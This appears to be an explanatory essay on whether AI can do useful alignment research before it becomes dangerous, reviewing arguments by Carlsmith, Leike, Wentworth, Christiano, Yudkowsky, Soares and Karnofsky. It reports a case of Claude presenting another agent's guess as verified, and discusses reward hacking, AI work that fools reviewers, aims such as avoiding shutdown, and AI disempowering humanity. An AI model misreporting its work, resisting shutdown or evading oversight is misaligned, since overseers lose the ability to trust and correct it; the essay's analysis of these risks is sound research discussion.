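# Can AI do useful alignment research before it is dangerous?

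## What alignment research involves, and three meanings of "dangerous"

Alignment research is work on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. It includes methods for training a system to be honest, tests that catch bad behaviour before release, and theory about what could go wrong with systems nobody has built yet. Most of it now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

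Many plans for safely building much more capable AI rely on AI to do a large part of this research, mainly for speed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that AI labour may soon drive capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems do more, or do the same at lower cost. If alignment research still depends on a small number of human experts then, they will probably run out of time, unless the problem turns out to be easy or developers slow down a great deal.

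The plans work only if there is a period when an AI system is good enough at alignment research to matter but still too weak, or too well behaved, to cause a catastrophe. Whether such a period exists depends on what "useful" and "dangerous" mean, and each word can mean several different things.

### A project from start to finish

An experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025 is a fair example of alignment research. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on examples of a narrow task. The researchers wanted to know whether this can change how a model behaves outside that task. They fine-tuned a model on examples that answered programming requests with insecure code and did not mention the security holes. Then they asked it open questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers were hostile to people, and some contained harmful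 advice.

Getting that result took one training run and a list of questions, but working out what it meant took more. Somebody had to decide which questions to ask and which answers to count as misaligned, since a rude or foolish answer may not be. The team also needed comparisons. A copy of the model trained on secure code did not show the effect, so fine-tuning on code could not be the whole cause. Another copy was trained on the same kind of insecure code, but with the user asking for it for a computer security class, and that copy behaved more or less normally. This suggests that the effect depends on what the code implies about the assistant's intentions. Other researchers can test that interpretation, because it predicts how other sorts of training data should affect a model.

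Colleagues judging such a paper ask whether the effect appears in other models, whether a more ordinary explanation fits the data equally well, and whether companies should change how they train their models. They can usually reach a view on these questions, but they can't settle them with a single number.

### Scored, experimental and conceptual research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge what he calls "number go up" work mainly by whether some precise measurement improved. A scored task in alignment might be to reduce how often a model flatters its users, or how often it reward hacks, which means raising its measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. If the measurement is sound, anyone can rank two attempts by their results.

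Experimental research, which Carlsmith calls "normal science", has no such number. Evaluators ask whether an experiment was informative, whether the interpretation fits the rest of the data, and what it predicts. Examples include the insecure-code study and 2025 work by Marks and colleagues, who examined whether different auditing techniques could uncover hidden objectives in language models. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about judging such research, because the established sciences have a good record of reaching agreement this way. Alignment researchers also have an advantage over neuroscientists, for example, because they can inspect and alter the models they study at will, and their experiments run at the speed of computers.

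Conceptual research is work that people have to judge mainly by thinking and arguing, rather than by experiment or formal proof. In alignment it includes deciding what a test should measure, working out how a future system might fail, and assembling scattered evidence into a case that a system is safe. Carlsmith's examples include early proposals for scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge alone. One of these proposals has AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He thinks people are much worse at evaluating conceptual research than experiments or formal proofs, and points to the long-running disagreements in philosophy and politics.

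The classification is based on how research is judged and has little to do with how hard the thinking is. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough in the ordinary sense, but physicists could check it with mathematics and observation, so it is normal science in Carlsmith's scheme. Work can also change category over time. Researchers once discussed deceptive AI mostly in theory, but models are now capable enough for them to test some of those ideas in experiments. A single project usually mixes the categories. In the insecure-code study, the share of misaligned answers is a number, explaining the result is normal science, and deciding what "misaligned" should mean is conceptual.

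This matters for automation because a developer who can tell good work from bad can train a model on that judgment, or at least keep adjusting the system until the work improves. Carlsmith expects several kinds of failure when developers can't reliably tell the difference, even if the model has no hidden agenda. The model may produce work that appeals to the evaluators' biases, or cheat on the evaluation. The evaluators may also have no idea how to judge the work.

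### Levels of usefulness

The easiest way for AI to help is to speed up human researchers. A model writes code, searches the literature or runs an experiment somebody else designed, and a person decides what to do with the output. Producing results that researchers would adopt, such as a training method they would use in their own systems after checking it, is harder. Replacing the best human researchers is harder still. Carlsmith uses the term "alignment MVP" (minimal viable product), borrowed from a 2022 proposal by Jan Leike, for AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. People might still supervise such a system, but they would no longer be needed for each step.

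Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 illustrates the distance between these levels. A system card is the report a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks when it releases it. Anthropic's staff looked for failures in a sample of about 5,600 working sessions. In one, a researcher who studies the inner workings of models asked Claude to load a set of transcripts and build a viewer for them. According to the accompanying notes, Claude Haiku 4.5 had produced the transcripts, but the researcher doubted this and asked for a check. Claude delegated the check to a second agent, which could not confirm the source and guessed Opus 4.7. Claude then reported that guess as something it had verified itself. The colleague who had made the dataset later confirmed that the notes were right.

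An assistant like this can help a researcher a lot, but its findings need checking before anyone builds on them. Anthropic called Opus 4.8 a capable research assistant that "is not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. But it also cautioned that a model with serious weaknesses compared with people might still accelerate research dramatically. A model's inability to replace researchers is therefore weak evidence that it makes little difference.

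### Dangerous in which sense

The most familiar danger is that a model could help people do great harm, chiefly by breaking into computer systems or making chemical or biological weapons. The bad intention can come entirely from the user. Developers can respond with refusals, filters and access restrictions, so a model with these skills may still be reasonably safe to release, as long as the safeguards hold and nobody steals the model.

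A model may also be dangerous because it speeds up AI development, even if nobody misuses it and it pursues no aim of its own. In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith describes a feedback loop in which AI systems help build more capable systems, which help build the next ones even faster. The harm comes later, if the loop produces systems that people do not know how to make safe.

"Dangerous" can also mean that a system could disempower people if it aimed to. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the countermeasures people have taken. A model can therefore stop being dangerous in this sense if people improve their defences, even if the model itself doesn't change. Once AI systems can disempower humanity despite those defences, people depend on the systems choosing not to.

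Carlsmith is not sure the sweet spot exists. Systems may already be able to disempower people by the time they are capable enough to help, or development may pass through the sweet spot too quickly for anyone to benefit much. Some critics go further and hold that skill at important research brings dangerous aims with it. But Carlsmith expects that any AI able to cause a loss of human control could also do alignment research at the level of top experts, so the research ability should arrive no later than the power to take over. This is only somewhat reassuring, because he also thinks developers may fail to get good research out of a system that could do it.

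### Company thresholds and published ratings

The large AI companies publish frameworks that name capability thresholds and the protections a model needs once it reaches them. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could substitute for the rare specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new types of such weapons.

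Anthropic considers its threshold for AI development crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. In practice, the company looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

Anthropic has no threshold that matches Carlsmith's idea of disempowerment. Its closest category covers AI systems that organisations rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could take misaligned actions that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic first decides whether a model falls into this category, then separately estimates the risk. A model can fall into it long before it could overpower anyone.

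Three Claude models matter most here because researchers have since used them to work on alignment problems. The ratings below come from the system card for Opus 4.8 and from Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.

| Model | Chemical and biological weapons | AI development | Misaligned action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026, older policy) | Under the higher line, with less certainty than Anthropic wanted | Under the line, but increasingly hard to rule out | Assessed in a separate risk report |
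| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Possibly over CB-1, and protected accordingly; under CB-2 | Under the line | Concern applies; risk "very low" |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | Possibly over CB-1, and protected accordingly; under CB-2 | Under the line | Concern applies; risk "very low" |

The meaning of "under the line" varies between rows. When Anthropic rated Opus 4.6, the AI development threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. The model had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily rule this out, so the company based its decision largely on staff impressions and a survey. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could do the job with the tools then available or expected soon, though some thought that powerful enough tooling might already bring it close. The later threshold, replacing the whole research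 staff or dramatically speeding up the field, is in some respects much harder to reach.

Anthropic has also reworded CB-2, which used to cover models that could "significantly help" capable groups and now covers models that could substitute for scarce experts. The company considers this a clarification and says its past verdicts would stand under either wording. But Anthropic is judging its own products against thresholds it can change, so its verdicts deserve less weight than a fixed test run by an outsider.

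The best outside evidence is on cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI uses this rating for a model that, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended systems, without a human directing it step by step. OpenAI still released Astra widely, with stronger protections, and reported that it was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

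In December, the UK government's AI Security Institute described an independent test in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute built a simulated company network with no deliberate way in and had its security design reviewed. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The result fits the "Critical" rating that OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra, though the test used only one network and the rating refers to many systems.

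The test conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore shows what the model can do when nothing restrains it. That is the right thing to measure for a capability threshold, but a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with the released version.

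A model can be advanced in one dangerous capability and well below the threshold for another. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model more capable than Opus 4.8, produced a full working exploit in 70.8% of trials in a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, against 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The test was run with safeguards off and some of the browser's own defences removed. Yet Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview, too, was not close to replacing its researchers and was below the threshold for automating AI development.

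Whether usefulness or danger comes first depends on which kind of each is being compared. If dangerous means skilled at cyberattack, the danger came before AI that could replace top researchers, and safety already depends more on safeguards and the AI's good behaviour than on its being too weak to do harm. If dangerous means able to speed up AI development dramatically, the danger may arrive at almost the same time as AI that can replace top researchers, since the experimental alignment research Carlsmith describes draws on much the same skills as capabilities research. But AI that assists alignment researchers arrived while Anthropic still rated its models below that threshold. None of these ratings directly measures AI's ability to disempower people, and whether useful alignment research will come before that danger is still mostly a matter of argument.

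## Leike's 2022 proposal: AI no smarter than human experts is enough

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed that people stop trying to solve the whole alignment problem by themselves. He argued that humanity can currently solve only a tiny fraction of all problems, and that a permanent solution to alignment may lie outside that fraction. He suggested aiming for a "minimal viable product", the software industry's term for the simplest usable version of a product. Here it would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research. People would use its results to align a more capable system, which would help them align the next one.

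This is a lower bar than the one Carlsmith later set under the same name. Leike's system only has to help people make faster progress, and people may keep doing part of the work for a long time.

### Why ordinary talent might be enough

The system would have to be more capable than the models of 2022, but Leike did not think it would have to be smarter than the best human experts. A computer works faster than a person and can try many things at once, so even a system with fairly ordinary talent could produce far more ideas than a human team. He asked what the best of 100 ideas from a future language model would look like, or the best of a million. Most of the ideas could be poor, as long as somebody could pick out the good ones. Leike finds it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with a good one.

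He also thought a shortage of people was holding the field back, since his colleagues had too few researchers to pursue all their promising projects. If AI could do the work, a company could make progress on alignment by spending money on computing power.

Leike listed other ways the system could be limited in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a longer essay from December 2022. It would not need access to the open internet or contact with large numbers of people. It could know little about biology or human society, and it would not have to pursue goals over long periods. It would not have to be fully aligned either. For instance, it might fail to mention some flaws it had noticed in a proposal, as long as people had another way to find them. It could also be slow and expensive to run, because it would work inside the company and would not have to compete with products built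 with less care. Leike expected all this to make it noticeably easier to align than a general-purpose agent that "acts in the world like a CEO".

Part of the list is out of date, because Leike expected that the system would not need to run arbitrary code. An agent that does experimental research has to write and run programs, often for hours. The agents that companies now use for research have more freedom than the adviser he described. This weakens his case that the system would be easy to keep harmless, but not his claim about judging ideas.

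Leike himself saw a drawback in the plan, which is that a similar system might speed up capabilities research more than alignment research.

### Is judging easier than doing?

Leike supports the claim with examples from many fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and buyers can compare phones they couldn't build. Companies spend far less time assessing their employees' work than the employees spend doing it. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved it, that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly.

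Leike's closest comparison is with academic peer review. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, once had pairs of committees review the same papers independently. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and agreement rose to 94% for the most highly rated papers.

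The 77% agreement is less impressive given that NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions. Two committees choosing at random at that rate would agree more than 60% of the time, mostly by rejecting the same papers. The actual committees disagreed on 23% of papers, so each rejected nearly half of what the other accepted. The reviews clearly contain information, but they are a weak filter. Two committees can also agree and be wrong, since both can overlook the same mistake.

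Leike also gives counterexamples. Without laboratory equipment, buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell whether a pill contains what its label lists, and the market is full of low-quality products. He accepts that his examples prove nothing about alignment research, and that work designed to deceive may be much harder to judge than honest work. He also leaves open how much easier it is to judge work than to do it when the judge can't test it in the real world, such as when reviewing a program without running it.

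Leike also argues that if people can't judge alignment proposals, human alignment research has the same problem. Someone might solve alignment but be unable to convince other developers, who would have no way of knowing whether the solution was any good. Every company would then have to find its own solution.

This is a good reply to people who distrust AI research but are content to rely on human research, though it does not show that the two are equally risky. Some readers of Leike's first essay thought he had the danger backwards. They argued that people accept informal arguments too readily and may adopt a proposal whose flaws nobody has found. One pointed to cryptography, where designing AES, a standard encryption method, took perhaps a tenth of the effort already spent learning how such systems fail, and there is still no proof that AES is secure. Another reader suggested that people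 might be better at judging proposals from humans trying to solve the problem than from a model optimizing for the highest possible score. They can also look at a human author's record on other problems.

### What a judge has to be good at

When good ideas are rare, a judge has to reject almost all the bad ones for most of the approved ideas to be good. Suppose an AI system produces 100 ideas, only one of which is good, and a judge approves 90% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones. On average, 0.9 good ideas and about 5 bad ones get through. The judge gives the right verdict about 95% of the time, but only about 15% of the ideas it approves are good, because it sees so many more bad ideas than good ones. If it approved only 0.1% of bad ideas, about 90% of the approved ideas would be good.

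| How the judge works | Good ideas approved | Bad ideas approved | Share of approved ideas that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 90% of good ideas and 5% of bad | 0.90 | 4.95 | 15% |
| Approves 90% of good ideas and 0.1% of bad | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Approves 10% of good ideas and 0.01% of bad | 0.10 | 0.01 | 91% |
| Two independent judges like the one in the top row, who must both approve | 0.81 | 0.25 | 77% |

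A judge can miss many good ideas and still be useful. The judge that approves only 10% of good ideas would need to see about 1,000 ideas for every good one it let through, but that many ideas are easy to get if a machine produces them. In the discussion under his first essay, Leike wrote that avoiding bad proposals matters much more than catching every good one, because more computing power can make up for the good ones the judge misses.

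To get from 15% to 90% in the example, the judge has to let through one-fiftieth as many bad ideas. Adding a second judge helps a lot, but only if the two make different mistakes. Two people with the same training may overlook the same flaw, and so may two copies of one model. Leike hoped that AI systems could act as extra critics. OpenAI had already found that people who read a model's criticisms of a text spotted 50% more flaws than people working alone, though the task was not hard for people.

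Taking the best of a million ideas creates a different problem. If the judge scores each idea and the developer takes the one with the highest score, the winner will tend to be an idea the judge has overrated, because each score reflects the judge's mistakes as well as the idea's quality.

Suppose that one bad idea in 10,000 has a flaw that the judge misses and that also makes the idea look better than any good one. For example, it might offer a simple guarantee of safety based on a false assumption that the judge believes. A search through 100 ideas has only about a 1% chance of finding one like this. Among a million ideas there will be about 99, and one of them will almost certainly rank first. The developer therefore gets a worse result by searching through more ideas, even though the AI and the judge haven't changed and nobody has tried to deceive anyone.

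How bad this gets depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. If they are small and random, a larger search still finds better ideas, although the top idea's score will be too high. The problem is serious when the judge occasionally scores an idea far higher than it deserves. Training a model on the judge's approval has a similar effect to searching, because it pushes the model towards whatever the judge likes. Leike agrees that any measure of alignment research will fail if developers optimise it too hard, but he expects some to be useful for a while before they have to be replaced.

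### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thought Leike had ignored the main problem. He wrote in the discussion under the 2022 essay that a developer who selects for proposals that look promising to a reviewer also selects for ones that fool the reviewer.

He later argued against the general principle that checking is easier than doing. He pointed out that the computer scientists' evidence for it comes from a class of problems defined by having solutions that are easy to check. Outside that class, checking can be harder than doing. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

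Paul Christiano, who had earlier led a language model alignment team at OpenAI, replied that someone who asks for a program that stops, and receives one they can't understand, can reject it and ask for one that obviously stops. Similarly, a reviewer can insist on clear research. This works well against work that is hard to follow, but it offers less protection against work that seems clear and is wrong. In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Other mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the mistake, although they had an exact statement of the problem and could check every step.

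Christiano also replied that people can often confirm a flaw easily once somebody has pointed it out. For example, it can be extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but much easier to check a specific claim that it has one. If AI critics can find the flaws, people only have to check the criticisms. Wentworth doubted that even this is reliable. In a jury trial, he argued, a lawyer may correctly identify a flaw in the other side's case and still fail to get the jury to see it.

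Wentworth made a broader case in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He begins with a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. The expert can't make the client understand why this is impossible. Wentworth thinks people who hand alignment research to AI will be like the client, because they won't know what to ask for or be able to tell a real expert from someone confident but incompetent. Often they won't notice that anything has gone wrong, so they can't improve by trial and error.

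Wentworth gives a deliberately crude example. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan. A colleague inspects the model's inner workings and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive them and decides to trust the answer. Nobody asks whether the answer is any guide to what will happen. Wentworth expects at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment to spot this mistake, and he expects real mistakes to be subtler.

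Wentworth's solution is for the people in charge to become experts themselves. Even partial expertise helps, because someone who understands more of the problem will catch more of the mistakes. But this is close to what Leike proposed, since he wanted alignment researchers to judge the AI's work. They disagree about whether those researchers have the right kind of expertise. Wentworth says they need to understand how to align systems much smarter than people, and nobody has such a system to study.

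A reviewer on the forum where the essay appeared thought it was unfair to the plans it criticised. The reviewer argued that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so a cautious client who moves one step at a time can still benefit from the arrangement. An AI could also learn to explain its work clearly. But the reviewer acknowledged that even if developers trained the AI to give good explanations on subjects they understand, they would still not know whether its explanations of alignment were equally good.

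Wentworth's objection is most serious for conceptual research, since researchers can at least try out a new training method that they don't fully understand.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth guessed that most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI stem from their disagreement about how easy it is to verify solutions. He wrote that if he changed his mind about that, his other views would mostly come to resemble Christiano's.

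### Christiano's optimism and his reservations

Christiano had set out his own position in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, who had published a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI would kill everyone. Christiano agreed with much of it, including that AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity. But he thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong about how useful AI would become before it was catastrophically dangerous.

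Christiano expected the abilities to arrive gradually. Well before AI systems could double the pace of AI research, they would begin to make small contributions by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes. By the time they could double that pace, he thought they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. Yudkowsky seemed to expect AI to improve itself extremely fast before it could make superhuman contributions to anything else. Christiano saw little reason to expect this, because he thought AI would improve itself by doing ordinary research and would gradually get better at it.

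Leike also rejected the idea that people couldn't check an AI's contributions to alignment. He wrote that in practical research and development, checking is much easier than doing in virtually every field. When readers asked for examples, he said that physicists can confirm general relativity explains the observations far more easily than they could have invented it, and that testing a computer chip is much easier than building one. Wentworth answered that in many fields most of the difficulty lies in knowing what questions to ask, which takes expertise. A person who can't program may see that a program works without realising that nobody will be able to modify it later.

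Christiano and Wentworth also disagreed about how much a reviewer can learn by taking longer. Commenting on Leike's essay, Christiano granted that it is easier to fool someone who reads a proposal quickly than to write a good one. But he thought that if well-informed critics spent a long time looking for flaws, doing good work would soon become easier than fooling them. Wentworth argued that proposals that only look good must vastly outnumber those that also are good, however skilled the reviewer. Christiano replied that the same argument would apply to human research, which sometimes succeeds. Wentworth answered that people can examine their own reasoning and often follow a colleague's, while an AI's real reasoning may be quite unlike the explanation it gives. Neither had measurements to settle the disagreement.

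Christiano was less confident about Leike's plan than his replies to Yudkowsky might suggest. In the same discussion he called it extremely important to build weak AI systems that help with alignment, but gave several ways delegation could fail. AI might be worse at alignment than at causing trouble, and so become catastrophically risky before it had solved the problem. He thought a milder failure was more realistic, in which AI does most of the work but people still have to do the parts it is bad at. Progress in alignment is also hard to recognise, so developers may not know what to train the AI to do. He thought this was a good reason for people to keep doing alignment research themselves, to learn what to look for.

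Christiano also had reservations about the advantage Leike gave most weight to, because some research has to happen in sequence. A thousand copies of a system can test a thousand ideas at once, but they can't start a step that depends on results they don't have yet. Faster thinking doesn't shorten an experiment that requires training a large model for months. Work that people do early could therefore be worth more than the same amount of work later, even if AI labour is plentiful by then. He added that alignment might be impossible, in which case it would be better to find out early. He concluded that getting good research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research directly.

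### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI turned the proposal into a company programme. It announced a new team, Superalignment, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its co-founders. The team aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people, within four years. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), an essay written in response, welcomed the resources but was deeply sceptical of the plan because it seemed to make the hard parts of the problem harder.

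Leike explained the plan in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team would first build and align an automated researcher of roughly human level. That system would mostly work on aligning its successor, which would be better at alignment research. After several rounds, the systems would be able to do the very different research that superintelligence might require. Leike expected AI to take over one type of task at a time rather than replace whole employees. He thought it would have to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks to produce a very large increase in output.

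If people did only 1% of the work and the other 99% took none of their time, they could in principle achieve a hundred times as much. But they also have to check that 99%. If checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it, they can't achieve more than ten times as much without handing over some of the checking too.

Leike still believed that the system would not need long-term goals. People could give it small, well-defined tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper, and then combine the results. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment requires a view of the whole project. Leike answered that people could include the broader aims in their instructions. They would train the system by judging whether its suggestion looked better than any direction they could have thought of, rather than waiting years to see whether it worked. This keeps the tasks short,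 but it also trains the system to suggest what looks good to the judge, and Wentworth expected the plan to fail for that reason.

The programme did not last long enough to test the idea. In December 2023 the team published a study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a question that automated researchers later worked on. Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team less than a year into its four-year schedule. Leike said that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. He joined Anthropic the same month to lead a new team whose work included automated alignment research.

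## The Soares and Karnofsky exchange: whether important research requires dangerous aims

Wentworth's objection to Leike's plan was about the people who would judge the AI's work, and another objection is about the AI itself. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think an AI would probably pick up dangerous aims while learning to do the important research, so it would likely be dangerous by the time it could do that research.

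### Red cars and blue cars

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued about this in a long online conversation that Soares moderated. Ngo was more hopeful than Yudkowsky, partly because he expected AI to eventually do most of the alignment work. Yudkowsky replied that this was an extremely dangerous job to give an AI, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He thought having a superintelligence design microscopic machines would be less dangerous, though still potentially lethal.

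Yudkowsky expected the skills behind science to be very close to the skills behind taking over the world, and he compared them to driving red cars and driving blue cars. In his analogy, developers might train a system to refuse to drive blue cars, but training it to drive red cars well would also make it able to drive blue ones. In his view, science and seeking power both involve searching for actions that bring about a chosen result, whether that means finding an experiment that will separate two hypotheses or a plan that will bring more power.

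The comparison is about ability, and an AI may never try to do something it can do. Yudkowsky accepted this. A system that can drive a blue car might never do so, but its developers would be relying on nothing inside it ever leading it to try.

Ngo doubted that the two skills were so close. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, could already do some reasoning without seeming to pursue goals of its own. He thought people want power mainly because seeking it resembles things they evolved to do, whereas evolution did very little to make human brains good at science. He concluded that it should be much easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that is equally good at taking over the world.

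Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but thought that anyone who didn't know what the tasks have in common would overestimate how different they are. Ngo answered that ignorance can also cause the opposite mistake, because people who don't know how various abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky accepted that too, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that anything able to see could also hear. Neither had a way to tell which mistake was larger in this case.

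They came closest to agreeing about mathematics. Yudkowsky thought an AI might prove theorems beyond human reach by memorising many shallow patterns and searching very hard, without developing goals in the outside world. If a computer-checked proof could save the world, he would have switched to that research at once. But he saw little overlap between proving theorems and doing alignment research. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. Scientists also have to form hypotheses about the real world and usually plan experiments to test them. Because Yudkowsky made this exception in 2021, even great success by AI in mathematics is only weak evidence against his view of alignment research.

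Ngo also suggested that an AI might be safer if it couldn't stay on track for long. Developers could train it on experiments lasting hours or days, so that it reasoned well over that time but lost track of what it was doing after a week or a month. Yudkowsky thought this was a reasonable precaution but that it might fail. He gave the example of Transformer-XL, a language model that could handle longer text than it was trained on. As he remembered it, the model learned from passages of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) and then coped with about 4,000. He also asked what a weakened AI would be used for, saying that he could build "a very safe rock" if a rock could save the world.

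Ngo thought that the ability to plan actions in the world comes in degrees, and that science needs far less of it than running a company does. Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered less than the underlying machinery. He said that asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine is not much different from asking them for a million.

Carlsmith agrees that an AI doing alignment research deals with more dangerous subjects, such as psychology, game theory and computer security, than one doing narrower science. But companies already train their models on internet text, which covers all of these. Keeping a model ignorant of them would require a very different kind of training. He thinks using an ordinary model for alignment research is worth the extra risk.

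### A definition both men accepted

Soares and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had a long written discussion in late 2022. Karnofsky had shown Soares drafts of his essays on AI risk, and Soares thought they left out one of the key difficulties. Karnofsky (2023) summarised the result in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, which Soares reviewed in full.

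They agreed that an AI is dangerous if three things are true of it together:

- It is powerful enough to disempower humans if it aimed to.
- It aims at convergent instrumental subgoals, which are useful for almost any goal. Examples are gaining resources, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.
- It does not reliably avoid what Karnofsky called "pretty obviously unintended/dangerous actions", such as designing and releasing a bioweapon.

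"Reliably" here refers to the situations the AI will face in use, which will probably differ from those in training. A model that helps a criminal break into a bank isn't dangerous in this sense unless it also has such aims, so the definition is narrower than the thresholds AI companies use.

Avoiding plainly unintended acts is a fairly modest requirement, since an AI could meet it without sharing human values or accepting shutdown in every imaginable situation. But Karnofsky could not write down a rule that separates plainly unintended acts from acceptable ones. Making a poisonous chemical, for example, might be monstrous in one setting and ordinary industrial work in another. An AI would have to learn the difference from examples, and what it learned might not hold in unfamiliar situations.

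The two men also agreed on one way to create a dangerous AI. If developers push a system to do creative things that people can't do, and reward it mainly for results, they strongly encourage convergent subgoals. They probably also teach it to avoid acts that look bad to its overseers when the overseers can punish them, rather than to avoid bad acts. This training stops protecting people once the AI is powerful enough that nobody can catch or stop it.

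They disagreed about whether some other kind of training could produce a useful researcher without this problem. They used "useful" to mean an AI that could have many new insights and challenge the field's assumptions, not just a coding assistant.

### A thousand times GPT-3

Karnofsky proposed a hypothetical training method that he considered much safer than most. Developers start with a model that has about a thousand times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as GPT-3, or about 175 trillion. They train it to predict text, with as much extra data and computing power as a model of that size needs.

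The two men simply assumed that this would make the AI capable of replacing today's best alignment researchers and solving most of the problem alone. In their scenario, the developers then use about ten episodes of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for what it does, to make the AI act exactly as one particular alignment researcher, called Alice, would.

Alice pursues some convergent subgoals, as everyone does, but she avoids terrible acts. Both men agreed that a perfect imitation of her would be safe. Karnofsky thought the method had two further advantages: it doesn't push the model to achieve superhuman results, and it uses so few rewards that the developers have little chance to teach the model the wrong lesson.

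He wanted to know how much safety depends on luck, and didn't expect anyone to build this system. If the method had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, he thought that more realistic methods with similar features might work too, and that the first powerful systems might be safe. If the chance was 10% or less, people would need a big advance, such as much better tools for understanding what happens inside models.

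Carlsmith calls it a very open question whether an AI that has learned by imitating a top researcher's output would behave like that researcher on problems its developers can't check. The AI would have to learn without seeing the researcher's private thoughts, and there may not be enough of the researcher's work to learn from. But he thinks people could learn a good deal about this from experiments.

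### Why Soares expected it to fail

Soares's argument holds only if two premises are true. The first is that research beyond known patterns requires pursuing convergent subgoals. The second is that an AI learns to reliably avoid plainly unintended acts only after it has learned to pursue those subgoals.

For the claim about research, Soares and Karnofsky used an example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. If human researchers have worked out what 10 artificial neurons in a model do, an AI could copy their method to analyse 1,000 more. After that, it has no clear instructions about what to do next. Its plan may include "think of new insights", but that is little help. The most useful examples to follow are then people who stepped back to understand the whole problem, gained general knowledge that might be useful later, or found what was blocking them and removed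 it. Soares thought these habits would also lead an AI towards power.

Soares was especially worried about reflection. Good researchers keep asking what they are trying to do and why, and sometimes change direction as a result. He doubted that an AI could learn to rethink its research plans in this way without also rethinking its larger goals. It might work out what it "really wants", and its developers would have no particular reason to expect to like the answer. He meant that the AI would develop new concepts and start to think differently, as people do when they work on hard problems, not that it would rewrite its own code.

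A researcher who commented on the exchange described spending several weeks trying to prove that a certain probability distribution must take a particular form, then deciding that it didn't. He asked why he had wanted the result and looked for a weaker one that would serve the same purpose. If an AI has the task of making systems that accept correction from people, finds this impossible as originally stated, and asks the same question, it will tend to look for loopholes. It is especially likely to find them where its own goal differs from what its developers intended.

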